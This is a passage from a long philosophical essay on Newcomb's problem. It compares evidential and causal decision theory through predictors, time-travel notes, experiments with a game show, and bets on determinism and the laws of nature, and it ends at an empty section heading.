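According to Leong, it is misleading to say that the past would be different if I made a different choice. This means only that a version of me who would have chosen differently belongs to a story with a different past. I may well wish to be the version with the million, but that wish concerns the evaluative "should". When a player asks what to do now, her past is already fixed, and the friend behind the boxes would give her the same advice whichever past she has.

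The one-boxer can say that the player doesn't yet know which version she is, and will find out by choosing. Leslie would go further, since he holds that "quasi-causing" is as good as causing for getting things done. But his example is an exact double, who can't fail to do what you do, whereas an ordinary predictor can be wrong.

### When a decision begins

Another way to defend one-boxing is to deny that the choice comes after the prediction. Viger and colleagues compare a decision to a golf swing. Instructors insist on a good follow-through, even though the ball has already left the club. The follow-through matters because a golfer can't perform the parts of a swing separately, and a swing that is going to end badly also strikes the ball badly. This involves no backward causation.

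They then describe a golfer with a sore shoulder who has studied decision theory. She reasons that once the ball is in the air, she has already hit it well or badly, so following through won't help and may hurt. She plans to stop her swing as soon as she has struck the ball, and as a result she hits one bad shot after another. In their view, two-boxers make the same mistake. The player's rationality joins the interview and the choice into a single process, and to get the million she has to be disposed to take one box and then follow through.

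Wolfgang Spohn defended a similar position in 2012, in passages the same paper quotes. He argued that the player decides at the time of the interview, and that this decision causes both the prediction and the later act of taking a box. On his account, a rational player is already committed to one box by then, even if she has never thought about the matter. Spohn admitted that this sounds strange and might be the weak part of his account. Viger and colleagues offer a friendly amendment, in which the player is only at the first stage of her decision during the interview and completes it when she acts.

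Neal rejects both versions because people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. This is a strong objection to Spohn, because a player who has never heard of the problem hasn't decided it in any ordinary sense. It is a weaker objection to the amended version, which allows her to change her mind several times after the interview. In that version, the predictor has only noticed signs of what she will finally decide. A player might convince herself that she will take one box, infer that she must have convinced the predictor too, and then reach for both. According to Viger and colleagues, the predictor will have foreseen that as well, and the opaque box will be empty.

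But the predictor's ability to foresee a change of mind doesn't mean that the player would have filled the box by sticking to her first intention. The golfer's trouble comes from a plan she has before she hits the ball, and a two-boxer can agree that the player should become a one-boxer before the interview if she can. After the interview, the prediction has already been made, just as the golfer's ball is already in the air after she hits it. If the golfer then feels her shoulder tearing and can stop her swing, she should.

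Viger and colleagues describe the player's psychology as a common cause of the prediction and the choice. This is awkward for them because the gene in Nozick's story is also a common cause, of the disease and the scholarly career, and there it was a reason not to act on the correlation. They therefore need the further claim that the interview and the choice are parts of one act.

They accept that a substitute should take both boxes. If the player falls ill just before the show and a friend whom nobody has interviewed takes her place, the friend's choice is independent of the prediction. Yet the friend would face the same box as the player and could cause the same things by choosing. Their choices differ only in what they are evidence of.

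To show the appeal of one-boxing, they also imagine that lifting the lid of the $1,000 box will, 99% of the time, open a trap door under the million. Few people would lift the lid. But a causal decision theorist wouldn't either, because in that game taking the $1,000 causes the loss of a million that was there a moment before.

### Whether the two sides are playing the same game

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, think that the two sides have been answering different questions. Gregory Benford had worked with Newcomb, who told him that he would take only the opaque box, because why fight a God-like being? The paper calls the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Write *y* for your choice and *g* for the prediction. Probability theory lets us build up the chance of any pair of them in two ways:

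- *P*(*y*, *g*) = *P*(*g* | *y*) × *P*(*y*)
- *P*(*y*, *g*) = *P*(*y* | *g*) × *P*(*g*)

Fearful uses the first equation, in which you set *P*(*y*), your probabilities of taking one box or both, and the predictor sets *P*(*g* | *y*), its accuracy given what you do. Your best strategy is then to take one box. Realist uses the second, in which the predictor sets *P*(*g*), the probability of each prediction, and you set the probabilities of your own choice, which don't depend on the prediction. Your best strategy is then to take both boxes.

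Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose you are equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is right 90% of the time about either choice. Then you take one box with probability 0.9 when it has predicted one box, and with probability 0.1 when it has predicted both. So your choice and the prediction are not independent, although Realist assumed they were. The same conflict arises for any accuracy above one half, unless you are certain to choose one way. They conclude that perfect prediction is a distraction and that Newcomb's question has no answer until someone specifies which game is being played.

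Neal objects that Realist's game is no longer Newcomb's problem, because it removes the predictor's skill. A two-boxer doesn't have to remove it. She can accept that the prediction depends probabilistically on her choice while denying that it depends causally on it. She then deliberately leaves the probabilistic dependence out of her calculation.

A variation that Wolpert and Benford describe supports Neal. They say that because time does not appear in their equations, the analysis stays the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice, and even if the predictor simply watches what you do. Realist would then be claiming that she could hide her choice from an observer. But if the predictor watches the choice before filling the box, taking only that box causes it to be full, so a causal decision theorist would take one box too. If the equations are the same for that game and for the sealed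 box, they leave out the causal difference that the two-boxer relies on.

### A predictor who sorts people

Some philosophers have doubted that Newcomb's problem could have an actual mechanism. Arif Ahmed called it a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face, and José Luis Bermúdez challenged its defenders to describe a complete case in which a rational player could have the required beliefs. Neal takes up the challenge by dropping the assumption that the predictor is nearly perfect. EDT and CDT already disagree when the predictor is right slightly more than half the time, and that accuracy doesn't require a being from another planet.

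Neal's predictor puts each player in a category, such as people with a college education and high blood pressure, and looks up what earlier players in that category did. In the simplest version, it fills the opaque box if most of them took one box and leaves it empty if most took both. This should work to some extent because groups differ in almost everything. Neal supposes that philosophy graduate students differ on average from the rest of the population in their fondness for popcorn and their skill at backgammon, so it would be a coincidence if they didn't also differ in how many boxes they take.

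In Newcomb's problem, the player must not be able to work out the prediction herself. Neal makes this point against a story in which Viger and colleagues poke fun at two-boxers. In the story, an oracle called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant takes both boxes, her classmates approve, and the opaque box is empty. But a philosophy student who knows how her classmates choose can infer that the box is empty before she decides, so she isn't facing Newcomb's problem. She would face it only if she were unsure what people in her category do.

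Neal repairs the story by making the player a former military intelligence officer who has just started graduate school and hasn't heard what the other students think. That creates a new difficulty if she considers herself unusual, because Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students and have no skill at predicting former intelligence officers. The problem arises only if nothing else the player knows affects how likely she thinks the predictor is to be right, given what she chooses.

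Suppose all this is in order and the accuracy is 90%. EDT still recommends one box, because the player doesn't know what people like her usually do, and her own choice is evidence about it. If she takes one box, most of them probably did too, so the predictor probably filled the box. But the predictor based its decision on what other people did in earlier games, and she can't change what they chose. Taking one box for the sake of the million would be like choosing a doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin. Neal argues that in cases like this it is rational to take both boxes.

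A convinced evidential theorist will still take one box, since the average winnings haven't changed. But the mechanism may change the choice of people who take one box because they feel that the predictor can't be beaten. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take one. EDT still favours one box at that accuracy, so anyone who switches to two isn't following it.

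Sorting people into categories won't produce a predictor who is almost never wrong. Neal thinks only a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts could be that accurate, and he recommends taking only one box, on causal grounds, if the predictor uses such a simulation.

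## The predictor who sees the future: when the choice causes the prediction

The predictors described so far work from facts about you that exist before you choose. Suppose instead that a time traveller watches you choose on Tuesday and goes back to Monday with a note of how many boxes you took. The predictor reads the note and puts the million in the opaque box if you took one box, or leaves it empty if you took both.

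In this game your choice is a cause of what the box contains. If you leave the $1,000, the box was full all along because you were going to leave it, so you haven't changed the past. CDT holds fixed only what your act does not cause, so it no longer holds the contents of the box fixed. If the traveller's notes are always right, taking one box causes you to have $1,000,000 and taking both causes you to have $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one box, as EDT already did. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) point out in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* that the two theories still have different reasons. A causal theorist needs to know how the choice affects the box, while an evidential theorist needs to know only that the notes are reliable.

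The two-boxer's reasoning depends on whether the choice affects the box, not on which comes first. Lewis noted that the predictor could instead guess at a choice you have already made. You might write "both" on a slip of paper on Monday, and the predictor might fill the box on Tuesday without seeing the slip. A two-boxer would reason the same way in this case. Putting the prediction first is just a quick way to rule out any ordinary influence of the choice on the box.

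Newcomb didn't believe in messages from the future. In 1970, with Benford and D. L. Book, he published a paper on an "antitelephone", a device for sending messages into the past. He argued that it was impossible because it would allow a contradiction.

A player who knows only the predictor's record can't tell a time traveller from a good psychologist. She could learn more by watching a game in which someone nobody has examined replaces the player at the last minute. A psychologist would have no evidence about the substitute, but a time traveller's notes would be as accurate as ever.

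Bourne and Caddick Bourne think that a causal theorist might take both boxes even here. In a case they call FLUKOMB, the predicting mechanism receives an accurate record of how many boxes you will actually take. If you decide to take both, you can win the million only through an accident, such as one arm going numb so that you pick up just the opaque box. You might reason that you will get at least $1,000 if the opaque box is empty and the million anyway if it is full, so you may as well try to take both. They accept that CDT doesn't require this reasoning, because a causal theorist could focus instead on the fact that successfully taking both boxes causes the opaque one to be empty.

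The expected sums strongly favour that second line of thought. Suppose one attempt in a hundred to take both boxes goes wrong in this way. Deciding to take both boxes then brings an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990, while deciding to take one brings $1,000,000. The two-boxer in FLUKOMB makes the same mistake as the air-raid fatalist, because she takes the million as given and ignores what would cause it to be there.

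### A suspicion of one in a thousand

Most people who met a predictor with a perfect record wouldn't know how it worked. Let *c* be your credence, or degree of confidence, that your choice causes the filling. If it doesn't, the contents are fixed, and the box is full with some probability *p* whatever you do. CDT then gives these expected sums:

- one-boxing: *c* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *c*) × *p* × $1,000,000
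- two-boxing: *c* × $1,000 + (1 − *c*) × (*p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

The terms containing *p* are the same in both lines, so they cancel. One-boxing is ahead by *c* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive whenever *c* is greater than 0.001. So a causal decision theorist should take one box if she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that her choice fills it. If the influence works only 90% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.00125.

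Dilip Ninan argued in 2014 that anyone facing Newcomb's problem ought to have at least a small credence that their choice causes the prediction. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, he used this to explain why taking one box appeals to people who don't have evidential intuitions. He also pointed to medical cases with the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which people don't find the equivalent choice as appealing.

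A two-boxer can reply that Nozick's rules set *c* at zero. That is fair for the problem as he stated it, but it is hard to be 99.9% sure of anything about a machine that has never been wrong. She might also say that tiny suspicions cancel out, since taking one box could just as well cause the box to be empty. But the predictor's record supports only the suspicion that taking one box causes it to be full.

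Raising the visible sum to $100,000 tests whether you take one box because you suspect that your choice causes the prediction. CDT then recommends one box only if *c* is above 0.1, while EDT still recommends it whenever the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. Someone who took one box because of a 1% suspicion should now take both, so anyone with the same suspicion and an excellent predictor who still takes one box is reasoning like an evidential theorist.

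### Two experiments with a game show

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two online experiments that used a version of Newcomb's problem without boxes. In it, you are on a game show, and the host offers you $1,000, which you can take or refuse. Before the show, a machine predicted your answer. If it predicted that you would refuse, the show paid $1 million into your bank account, which you may not check. The machine has made two million predictions and has never been wrong. Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to one-boxing.

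The experimenters recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk for one study and Prolific for the other. Both are websites where people do small tasks for pay.

| | Mechanical Turk study | Prolific study |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 343 | 320 |
| People kept after attention and comprehension checks | 99 | 92 |
| What the story says about the machine's method | Nothing | It collects information about you before you arrive |
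| Comprehension questions about the payoffs | Two, both about correct predictions | Four, including wrong predictions |
| One-boxers | 84 (84.8%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| Two-boxers | 15 (15.2%) | 61 (66.3%) |

The paper attributes the difference to people's tacit assumption that their choice affects the money, an assumption the second study weakened. The extra sentence about the machine's method was meant to rule out information from the future. But the paper argues that this sentence probably didn't make most of the difference, because participants in Shafir and Tversky's 1992 study had read something similar and most still took one box. It gives more weight to the comprehension questions. To answer all four, people had to work out what they would get if the machine was wrong, which may have made them notice that whether the million was in their account was already settled.

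This is plausible, but the studies can't confirm it, because they differed in the story, the questions and the website. Neither study, as reported, included a question about whether people thought their choice could affect the prediction. Working out all four payoffs is also close to rehearsing the dominance argument, which might persuade someone whose beliefs about causes hadn't changed. And a person who has just calculated what happens when the machine is wrong may trust it less.

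One result suggests that some of them did. The experimenters asked people to imagine waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had chosen, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. In the Prolific study, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000. If you trust the machine, that is bad news, because you almost certainly don't have the million. Perhaps these people doubted the machine, or took the question to be asking whether they stood by their choice.

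The paper also tested whether two-boxers care less about the past, and they didn't seem to. In the Prolific study, about 38% of two-boxers preferred to have pains in the past and pleasures in the future, compared with 42% of one-boxers.

One argument for EDT is that most people take one box, that this reveals an evidential intuition, and that a good theory should respect that intuition. These results weaken the argument, because the majority depends on how experimenters present the problem, and some one-boxers may be causal reasoners who think their choice affects the money. For the same reason, a causal decision theorist needn't conclude that most people choose irrationally. But the experiments don't show what we should do if we are sure that our choice has no effect on what is in the box.

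### Schmidt's dwarfs

Schmidt wanted to describe a deterministic universe with classical physics in which a choice influences the past without time machines or faster-than-light particles. In his story, you find two open boxes on the kitchen table on your birthday. One holds a cheque for £1,000. The other looks empty, but a note explains that the dwarfs have left one of their invisible cheques in it. That cheque is for £1,000,000 if they predicted you would leave the £1,000, and for nothing if they predicted you would take it. You have one minute to decide.

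You think your sister is playing a joke, so you take the £1,000, and the bank gives you nothing for the other box. Over the next few months, thousands of people report the same game, and the dwarfs are always right. A year later, the boxes are on your table again.

The dwarfs can measure the particles in your body precisely enough to calculate what you will do for the next 24 hours. They write the tiny cheque almost a day before you choose. They can also produce things on a human scale, such as letters, by nudging particles, but a nudge takes at least 24 hours and one minute to have so large an effect. By the time they know your choice, it is too late to tell you or do anything that would make the prediction false. Schmidt uses this delay to show that his story creates no causal loops.

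Schmidt argues that by leaving the £1,000 you influence what the dwarfs wrote the day before. You leave it so that they will have written a million, and a means to something is ordinarily among its causes. He also imagines a crueller game in which tiny robots kill a dwarf if they predict that the player will take the £1,000. If a greedy player knows this and takes the money, Schmidt expects a court to convict him of killing the dwarf, even though she died before he chose.

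Nothing in the story runs backward in the ordinary sense, and Schmidt concedes much of this. No matter or energy travels into the past, and a dwarf technician could describe everything with causes that run forward in time, where the state of your particles causes the prediction and, separately, your choice. Schmidt calls this the mechanical description. He thinks people living in such a world would prefer a human description, in which the player greedily took the £1,000 and a dwarf died as a result. He holds that the best description depends on what we want it for.

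Schmidt rejects the objection that the prediction and the choice merely share a common cause. He argues that in a deterministic world any two events share one, because the whole earlier state of the universe led to both, so if that ruled out causation, nothing would cause anything. This doesn't answer the two-boxer. When you press a light switch, the pressing and the light both result from the state of the world a century ago, but the pressing is also part of the chain of causes that leads to the light, whereas leaving the £1,000 isn't part of the chain that leads to the dwarfs' cheque.

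The dwarfs' advice also supports the two-boxer. Before your second game, you write to ask them what to do, and they recommend leaving the £1,000. They explain that this advice is useful only because they haven't yet made the prediction, and that any advice afterwards would be futile. If their advice can help only if it arrives before the prediction, its influence runs forward in time.

The trial is harder to dismiss, because few of us would take £1,000 in those circumstances. But we can refuse the money without believing in backward causation. If a life is at stake, even a very small chance that taking the money affects the outcome is a good reason to leave it. We might also blame the player for being willing to let the dwarf die, whether or not he killed her.

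### Price's view and Edmonds's change of mind

David Edmonds argued for taking both boxes against Arif Ahmed in the Guardian in 2016. In the newspaper's poll, 53.5% of 31,854 readers sided with Ahmed. Edmonds wrote in *Thought experiment 14* (July 2025) that conversations with Huw Price had changed his mind. He had assumed that causes always precede their effects, and he now thinks that quantum mechanics requires backward causation or at least allows it. If so, he writes, the paradox dissolves.

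Edmonds quotes Price's own argument, which doesn't mention physics. Price describes himself as an old pragmatist for whom "causes are just means to ends". If an act gets you something you want, it counts as a cause of that thing. Price wants the predictor to put the million in the box, and taking one box gets him that, so taking one box is a cause of the money being there.

In 2012 Price gave a more exact version, called EviCausalism, which Bourne and Caddick Bourne quote. On this view, *B* depends causally on *A* if and only if an expert agent working out the value of bringing about *A* would take *P*(*B* | *A*) to differ from *P*(*B*). The evidential judgement comes first, and causal claims summarise it.

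Price supports this with a game about a coin. God offers you an opaque box that will contain a million tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. You may also take a visible thousand. Satan, who can see the future, tells you that the coin lands tails in 99% of the games in which people take only the box, and heads in 99% of those in which they take the thousand too. Price thinks that you should take only the box, and that doing so raises the chance of tails.

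The example raises a difficulty for Lewis. He held that you should normally be 50% confident that a fair coin will land tails, but he seems to have allowed that news from the future could override this. Price argues that anyone who relies on such news is reasoning as one-boxers do. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that a causal theorist can reasonably ignore Satan and stick to the known chances, though Price calls someone who does this a "mad-dog objectivist".

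Price doesn't count every correlation as causal. On his view, choosing a doughnut isn't a cause of having grown up in Berlin, because that correlation, unlike the predictor's record, wouldn't survive people's attempts to exploit it. So he has a principled reason to treat the two cases differently, which a one-boxer needs.

But calling one-boxing a cause doesn't settle the choice. Suppose a two-boxer learns exactly how the predictor scanned her brain on Monday and filled the box. If Price then tells her that taking one box is a cause of the filling, she learns nothing more about the brain, the scan or the box. She can accept his use of "cause" and restate her principle without the word, saying that she should ignore whatever her act doesn't physically help to produce. They would still disagree about how many boxes to take. Price can't use his definition to win the argument, because it relies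 on a step the two-boxer never accepted. Before anyone can call one-boxing a cause, his expert has to decide that the million is more likely given one-boxing and that this is the probability to act on.

If quantum mechanics involved backward causation, that would be a new fact about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physicists and philosophers sometimes appeal to backward causation to account for entanglement, in which measurements on separated particles are correlated in ways that are hard to explain as usual. They suggest that a measurement might influence an earlier state of the particles. Philosophers disagree about whether this fits with the rest of physics. The encyclopedia cites Evans, who thinks nothing we know about the structure of reality excludes it, and Maudlin, who warns that accepting it would mean giving up the picture of the past generating the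 future.

Even if Evans is right, it doesn't follow that your choice can affect what is in the opaque box. An examiner who scans your brain or asks you questions gets information by ordinary means, and your later choice would have to influence that information. A predictor who learned your choice this way would in effect be receiving a message from the future. Quantum theory gives us no way to send messages through entanglement, so an influence hidden in entanglement couldn't explain the predictor's record. The encyclopedia suggests that backward causation would be less puzzling if it applied only to processes that people can't control, but people can control which boxes they take.

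Edmonds could reply that he needs a credence of only one in a thousand, but it has to be a credence that his choice affects this box. He might think it 10% likely that backward causation occurs somewhere in physics and still be nearly certain that it has nothing to do with the money. He also writes of the past being "altered", which even defenders of backward causation usually deny is possible.

### When the news reaches the player

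The time traveller could bring his note to you instead of to the predictor. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow asks how to decide when you have foreknowledge, meaning knowledge of future events that those events themselves have caused. He argues that such cases create no new problem for CDT.

In one of Gallow's examples, taken from J. T. Roberts, it is Christmas Eve and there are two presents under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains the year's most popular toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on either present. An oracle who can see the future tells you that whichever present you put the sticker on will turn out to contain the toy. It is tempting to put the sticker on your own. Roberts concludes that doing so causes Santa to have given you the toy.

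Gallow disagrees. Where you put the sticker is evidence about what Santa did but doesn't affect what he did, so CDT is indifferent about where you put it. To show this, he imagines that your sister makes the choice instead and must pay $90 to put the sticker on her own present, while you can see inside both. Whatever you see, she would be wasting the money. The story does contain backward causation, since a later event causes the oracle's earlier report, but that gives a causal theorist no reason to act, because her choice doesn't affect the thing she wants.

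Some news from the future should change what you do. Suppose you can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads. Normally the bet would gain you $25 on average, but the oracle tells you that the coin will land tails. CDT would wrongly recommend betting if it still used the 50% chance. Gallow solves this by holding fixed everything that doesn't depend causally on your choice, including how the coin actually lands. Betting would then lose you $50, so you should refuse.

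A harder example goes back to a letter Lewis wrote in 1982. In Gallow's version, you are a pauper about to go into battle. Armour would cost your life's savings and raise your chance of surviving from 10% to 90%. The oracle tells you that you will survive, but not whether you will buy the armour. Lewis wrote of his own version, "I have no idea—there are excellent reasons both ways."

The oracle said that you would survive, not that you would survive whatever you did. If you are going to buy the armour, it may be the reason you survive. Gallow therefore thinks that many people would be under a fatalistic illusion here, because they would say that you may as well save the money since you will survive anyway. He supposes that you value your life ten times as much as your savings, and he writes *C* for your credence that you will buy. The expected values are then 9 + *C* for buying and 11 − 9*C*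 for not buying, so buying is better if *C* is above one fifth and worse if it is below. According to CDT, then, you should buy the armour if you are nearly sure that you will, and not if you are nearly sure that you won't. Gallow considers this a flaw in CDT, but one that it also has in cases without an oracle.

Nikk Effingham thinks time travel gives a causal theorist more reason to act on news. In his example, which Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss, you are at an archaeological dig where you may keep whatever you find. A newspaper from the future reports that someone with one thumb will find a statue you badly want. Everyone else at the dig seems to have both thumbs, and you have a pair of hedge clippers. Effingham thinks you should cut off one of your thumbs.

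They reply that losing a thumb wouldn't help you dig, so it is hard to see why you would then find the statue. Someone else might lose a thumb and find it instead. If you assume that everyone else will keep both thumbs, then, given the report, you are assuming that you will find the statue and lose a thumb. If the newspaper had reported that outright, you would be pleased about the statue and sorry about the thumb, and you would have no reason to pick up the clippers.

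### Looking foolish

Bourne and Caddick Bourne conclude from these cases that Newcomb problems are very good at making rational people look absurd but can't test which theory of rational choice is correct, because each side is right by its own standards and wrong by the other's.

They compare this to walking under a ladder. You aren't superstitious, so you ignore a friend's warning and take the shorter way under it. You immediately trip, your keys fall down a drain and a car runs over your hat. You look as if you made a mistake, although you didn't. A two-boxer with $1,000 is in a similar position when one-boxers ask why she isn't rich. A one-boxer with a million looks foolish too, because she left behind $1,000 she could have taken, and the two-boxer can ask why she isn't richer.

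The comparison makes the two-boxer's trouble seem more accidental than it is. Tripping after you walk under a ladder is a coincidence, and if it happened to nearly everyone, you would have to reconsider what you believe about ladders. Two-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000, and they know this beforehand. Bourne and Caddick Bourne recognise the difference. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers and two-boxers already agree about what will happen to each of them, so a two-boxer has no false prediction to correct.

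Their account may explain why the argument has lasted so long, but it doesn't settle what a player should do now. They do suggest that a person may sometimes choose against her own theory because she can't bear to look ridiculous. They also accept that if a case is constrained enough, nobody may have any reason to take both boxes, and then neither side can make fun of the other. The game with the time traveller's note seems to be such a case, provided that people who decide to take both boxes nearly always succeed.

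## A bet on the past: choosing when the past and the laws settle the act

Causal decision theorists sometimes dismiss Newcomb's problem because nobody will ever meet the kind of predictor it describes. Richard Jeffrey thought only a "space cadet" could believe in one. Arif Ahmed, who defended one-boxing in the Guardian, devised a case with the same structure but no predictor. The agent only has to believe in determinism, as many sensible people do.

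*Causal Decision Theory is false* presents the case as an offer from Billy to Suzie. Billy has a proposition, P, written on a slip of paper in his pocket. Suzie must take one of two bets that P is true. In Bet 1 she risks $1 to win $10, and in Bet 2 she risks $10 to win $1.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Before Suzie chooses, Billy tells her that P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will now take Bet 2. (In the careful version, she accepts Bet 2 by lowering her hand, and P is about her hand, so P doesn't have to mention a bet on itself.) Suzie believes Billy. She is also a compatibilist who is certain that determinism is true, so she thinks she is free to take either bet and that the past has already settled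 which one she will take.

CDT arrives at its advice like this:

1. P is about the remote past and the actual laws, and Suzie can't causally affect either.
2. So P has the same probability, *p*, in the calculation for each bet.
3. Bet 1 is worth *p* × $10 − (1 − *p*) × $1, which is $11*p* − $1.
4. Bet 2 is worth *p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $10, which is $11*p* − $10.
5. Bet 1 is ahead by $9 whatever *p* is, so Suzie should take Bet 1.

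But if she does, she is certain to lose:

1. Suppose Suzie takes Bet 1. Since determinism is true, the past and the laws determined that she would.
2. They therefore didn't determine that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1.
3. Suppose she takes Bet 2 instead. Then the past and the laws determined that, so P is true and she wins $1.

Suzie and Billy can both work this out before she chooses. If she follows CDT, Billy can repeat the offer and collect a dollar every time. Ahmed tried the case on people in philosophy seminars and in pubs, and all of them preferred Bet 2, including the causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory doesn't really recommend Bet 1.

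After losing her dollar, Suzie could try Lewis's defence of two-boxers and say that P was false all along, so there was never any $10 for her to win, and she would have lost $10 on Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box do sometimes find it empty, because the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. But if determinism is true, nobody ever loses $10 on Bet 2, and Suzie could lose it only if something broke a law of nature. Ahmed shows this by replacing the table's columns with one for the laws holding over the next five minutes and one for their failing. Bet 1 loses $1 in the first column and wins $10 in the second, so taking it amounts to betting against the laws of nature.

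### What to hold fixed

If determinism is true, ordinary choices are like Suzie's in that the past and the laws settle them too. If you ordered the soup at lunch, you can imagine having ordered the salad only by changing something in the past or allowing an exception to the laws. Sandgren and Williamson (2020) say in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* that determinism always supplies a kind of infallible predictor in the background.

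At lunch it doesn't matter which of the two you change, because the salad would have tasted the same either way. It matters to Suzie because her winnings depend on what the past and the laws determine her to do.

The same fact about past and laws is behind the best-known argument that determinism is incompatible with free choice. Peter van Inwagen called it the consequence argument:

1. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past.
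2. What happened before we were born is not up to us.
3. What the laws of nature are is not up to us either.
4. So the consequences of these things, including our present acts, are not up to us.

If van Inwagen is right and determinism is true, Suzie has only one bet open to her, and you only ever had the soup.

Lewis replied in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). He supposed that he had just put his hand down on his desk, that the past and the laws had determined this, and that he could have raised his hand instead. If he had raised it, something would have broken a law. Lewis accepted that he was able to raise his hand even though an event would then have broken a law, but he denied that he was able to break a law himself, by doing something that either was such an event or caused one. The law-breaking event, a "tiny miracle", would have happened just before he raised his hand, so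 raising his hand would not have caused it.

Lewis holds that the laws are not up to us, in the sense that we can't break them, but that this doesn't show we couldn't have acted otherwise.

This is a good defence of Suzie's freedom, since it lets her count Bet 1 as an option even if the past has determined that she will take Bet 2. But CDT, in its usual form, then evaluates Bet 1 by what she would win if she took it. If P is true and we hold the past fixed, she would win $10, because a miracle would have switched her choice and left P true. Lewis needed the miracle only to explain what "could have" means, but here it makes Bet 1 look profitable. Sandgren and Williamson accept that an agent may be able to do something that would involve a breach of the laws, but deny that it can be rational to do it for the sake of what the breach would bring.

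Price's account of causation offers Suzie a quick solution. If a cause is whatever an agent can use as a means to an end, then taking Bet 2 causes P to be true, and CDT recommends it. Ahmed answers that every human act would then affect every past event that helped to determine it, even events from 10 million BC or earlier. He thinks a theory with that result is no longer about causation. Price's account also wouldn't help a two-boxer, since it supports taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

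### The bet on the laws

If miracles cause the trouble, a causal theorist might hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) explains why this is a problem for anyone who favors the dominance argument. He starts with another of Ahmed's cases, in which you bet on the laws.

Let D be the claim that certain deterministic laws, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, hold without exception. You think D is more likely true than false. You must either endorse D by raising your hand or deny it by keeping your hand down. You care only about being right, so obviously you should endorse it.

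CDT with miracles gives a different answer. Suppose D is true and you are going to endorse it. You will be right, but if you had denied it, a miracle would first have created an exception to D, and you would still have been right. If D is true and you are going to deny it, you will be wrong, but if you had endorsed it, a miracle would have made D false, and you would still have been wrong. If D is false, denying it can't do worse than endorsing it. So denying D never does worse, however confident you are that it is true.

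Elga's second case is called Newcomb on the past. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you now raise your hand. You very much want H to be true, but you would slightly prefer to keep your hand down. H is already true or false and you can't affect it, so the dominance argument implies that you should keep your hand down, just as it implies that you should take both boxes.

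Elga calls a decision theory "suppositional" if it evaluates an act by supposing that you do it and averaging the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on that supposition. EDT and the standard versions of CDT all do this, though they differ in how they suppose the act. Elga proves that no suppositional theory can recommend both endorsing D and keeping your hand down in Newcomb on the past.

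The agent has the same beliefs in both cases. Let *a* be the probability that D is true, supposing that you raise your hand. Let *d* be the probability that D is false and H is true, supposing that you don't. The proof then goes as follows:

1. If you raise your hand, you are right about D with probability *a*. If you keep it down, you are right whenever D is false, which has a probability of at least *d*. So endorsing D can be the better act only if *a* is greater than *d*.
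2. If you raise your hand and D is true, the state of the world in 1900 must have led to your raising it, so H is true. Supposing that you raise your hand, then, H has a probability of at least *a*.
3. If you keep your hand down and D is true, H must be false. Supposing that you keep it down, then, H can be true only along with the falsity of D, so its probability is *d*.
4. The dominance argument favours keeping your hand down however much you care about H and however little about your hand. A suppositional theory can agree only if keeping your hand down doesn't make H less probable, so *a* can't be greater than *d*.

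Steps 1 and 4 contradict each other. Elga, himself a causal decision theorist, thinks there are viable ways to avoid the contradiction but admits he wishes he did not have to choose among them.

His proof is about Newcomb on the past, not the ordinary game. The predictor can be wrong in the ordinary game, so the million and the laws don't together entail what you will do there. A causal theorist could therefore reject the dominance argument in Elga's case and still take both boxes in the ordinary game, if she can explain the difference.

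### Is Suzie making a decision?

One explanation is that Suzie has nothing to decide. Howard Sobel argued in 1988 that someone facing a predictor who can't be wrong cannot consistently think that both acts are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson point out that if this reasoning worked for Suzie, it would work for every choice in a deterministic world, so compatibilists already reject it.

James Joyce's 2016 version avoids this result. When you decide whether to carry an umbrella, you can divide the possibilities into rain and no rain. You could also include what the laws determine you to do, but you don't need to, and you have a real decision as long as you leave it out. Suzie has to include it because she is betting on it. Joyce concludes that she is engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one", meaning that she is finding out what she will do.

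CDT can then still recommend two boxes in the ordinary game, because it never recommended Bet 1 to Suzie. But it gives no advice to someone who can see that one bet will win her a dollar and the other will cost her one. Sandgren and Williamson also ask why caring about a deterministic fact should turn a decision into a discovery. An agent who doesn't know what the past has determined can still weigh both bets.

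They add a case in which the past and the laws rule out only one of three acts, and you don't know which:

| | The past rules out A | The past rules out B | The past rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Act B | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Act C | $10 | $10 | $0 |

Two acts remain possible in every column, so you have a real choice here, and Joyce can't dismiss this case as no decision at all. If you are confident that the first column is the true one, then according to CDT, you should do A to get the $100. But you won't do A in that column, so A never pays anything, and the sensible advice is to do B or C.

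### Crossing out the impossible outcomes

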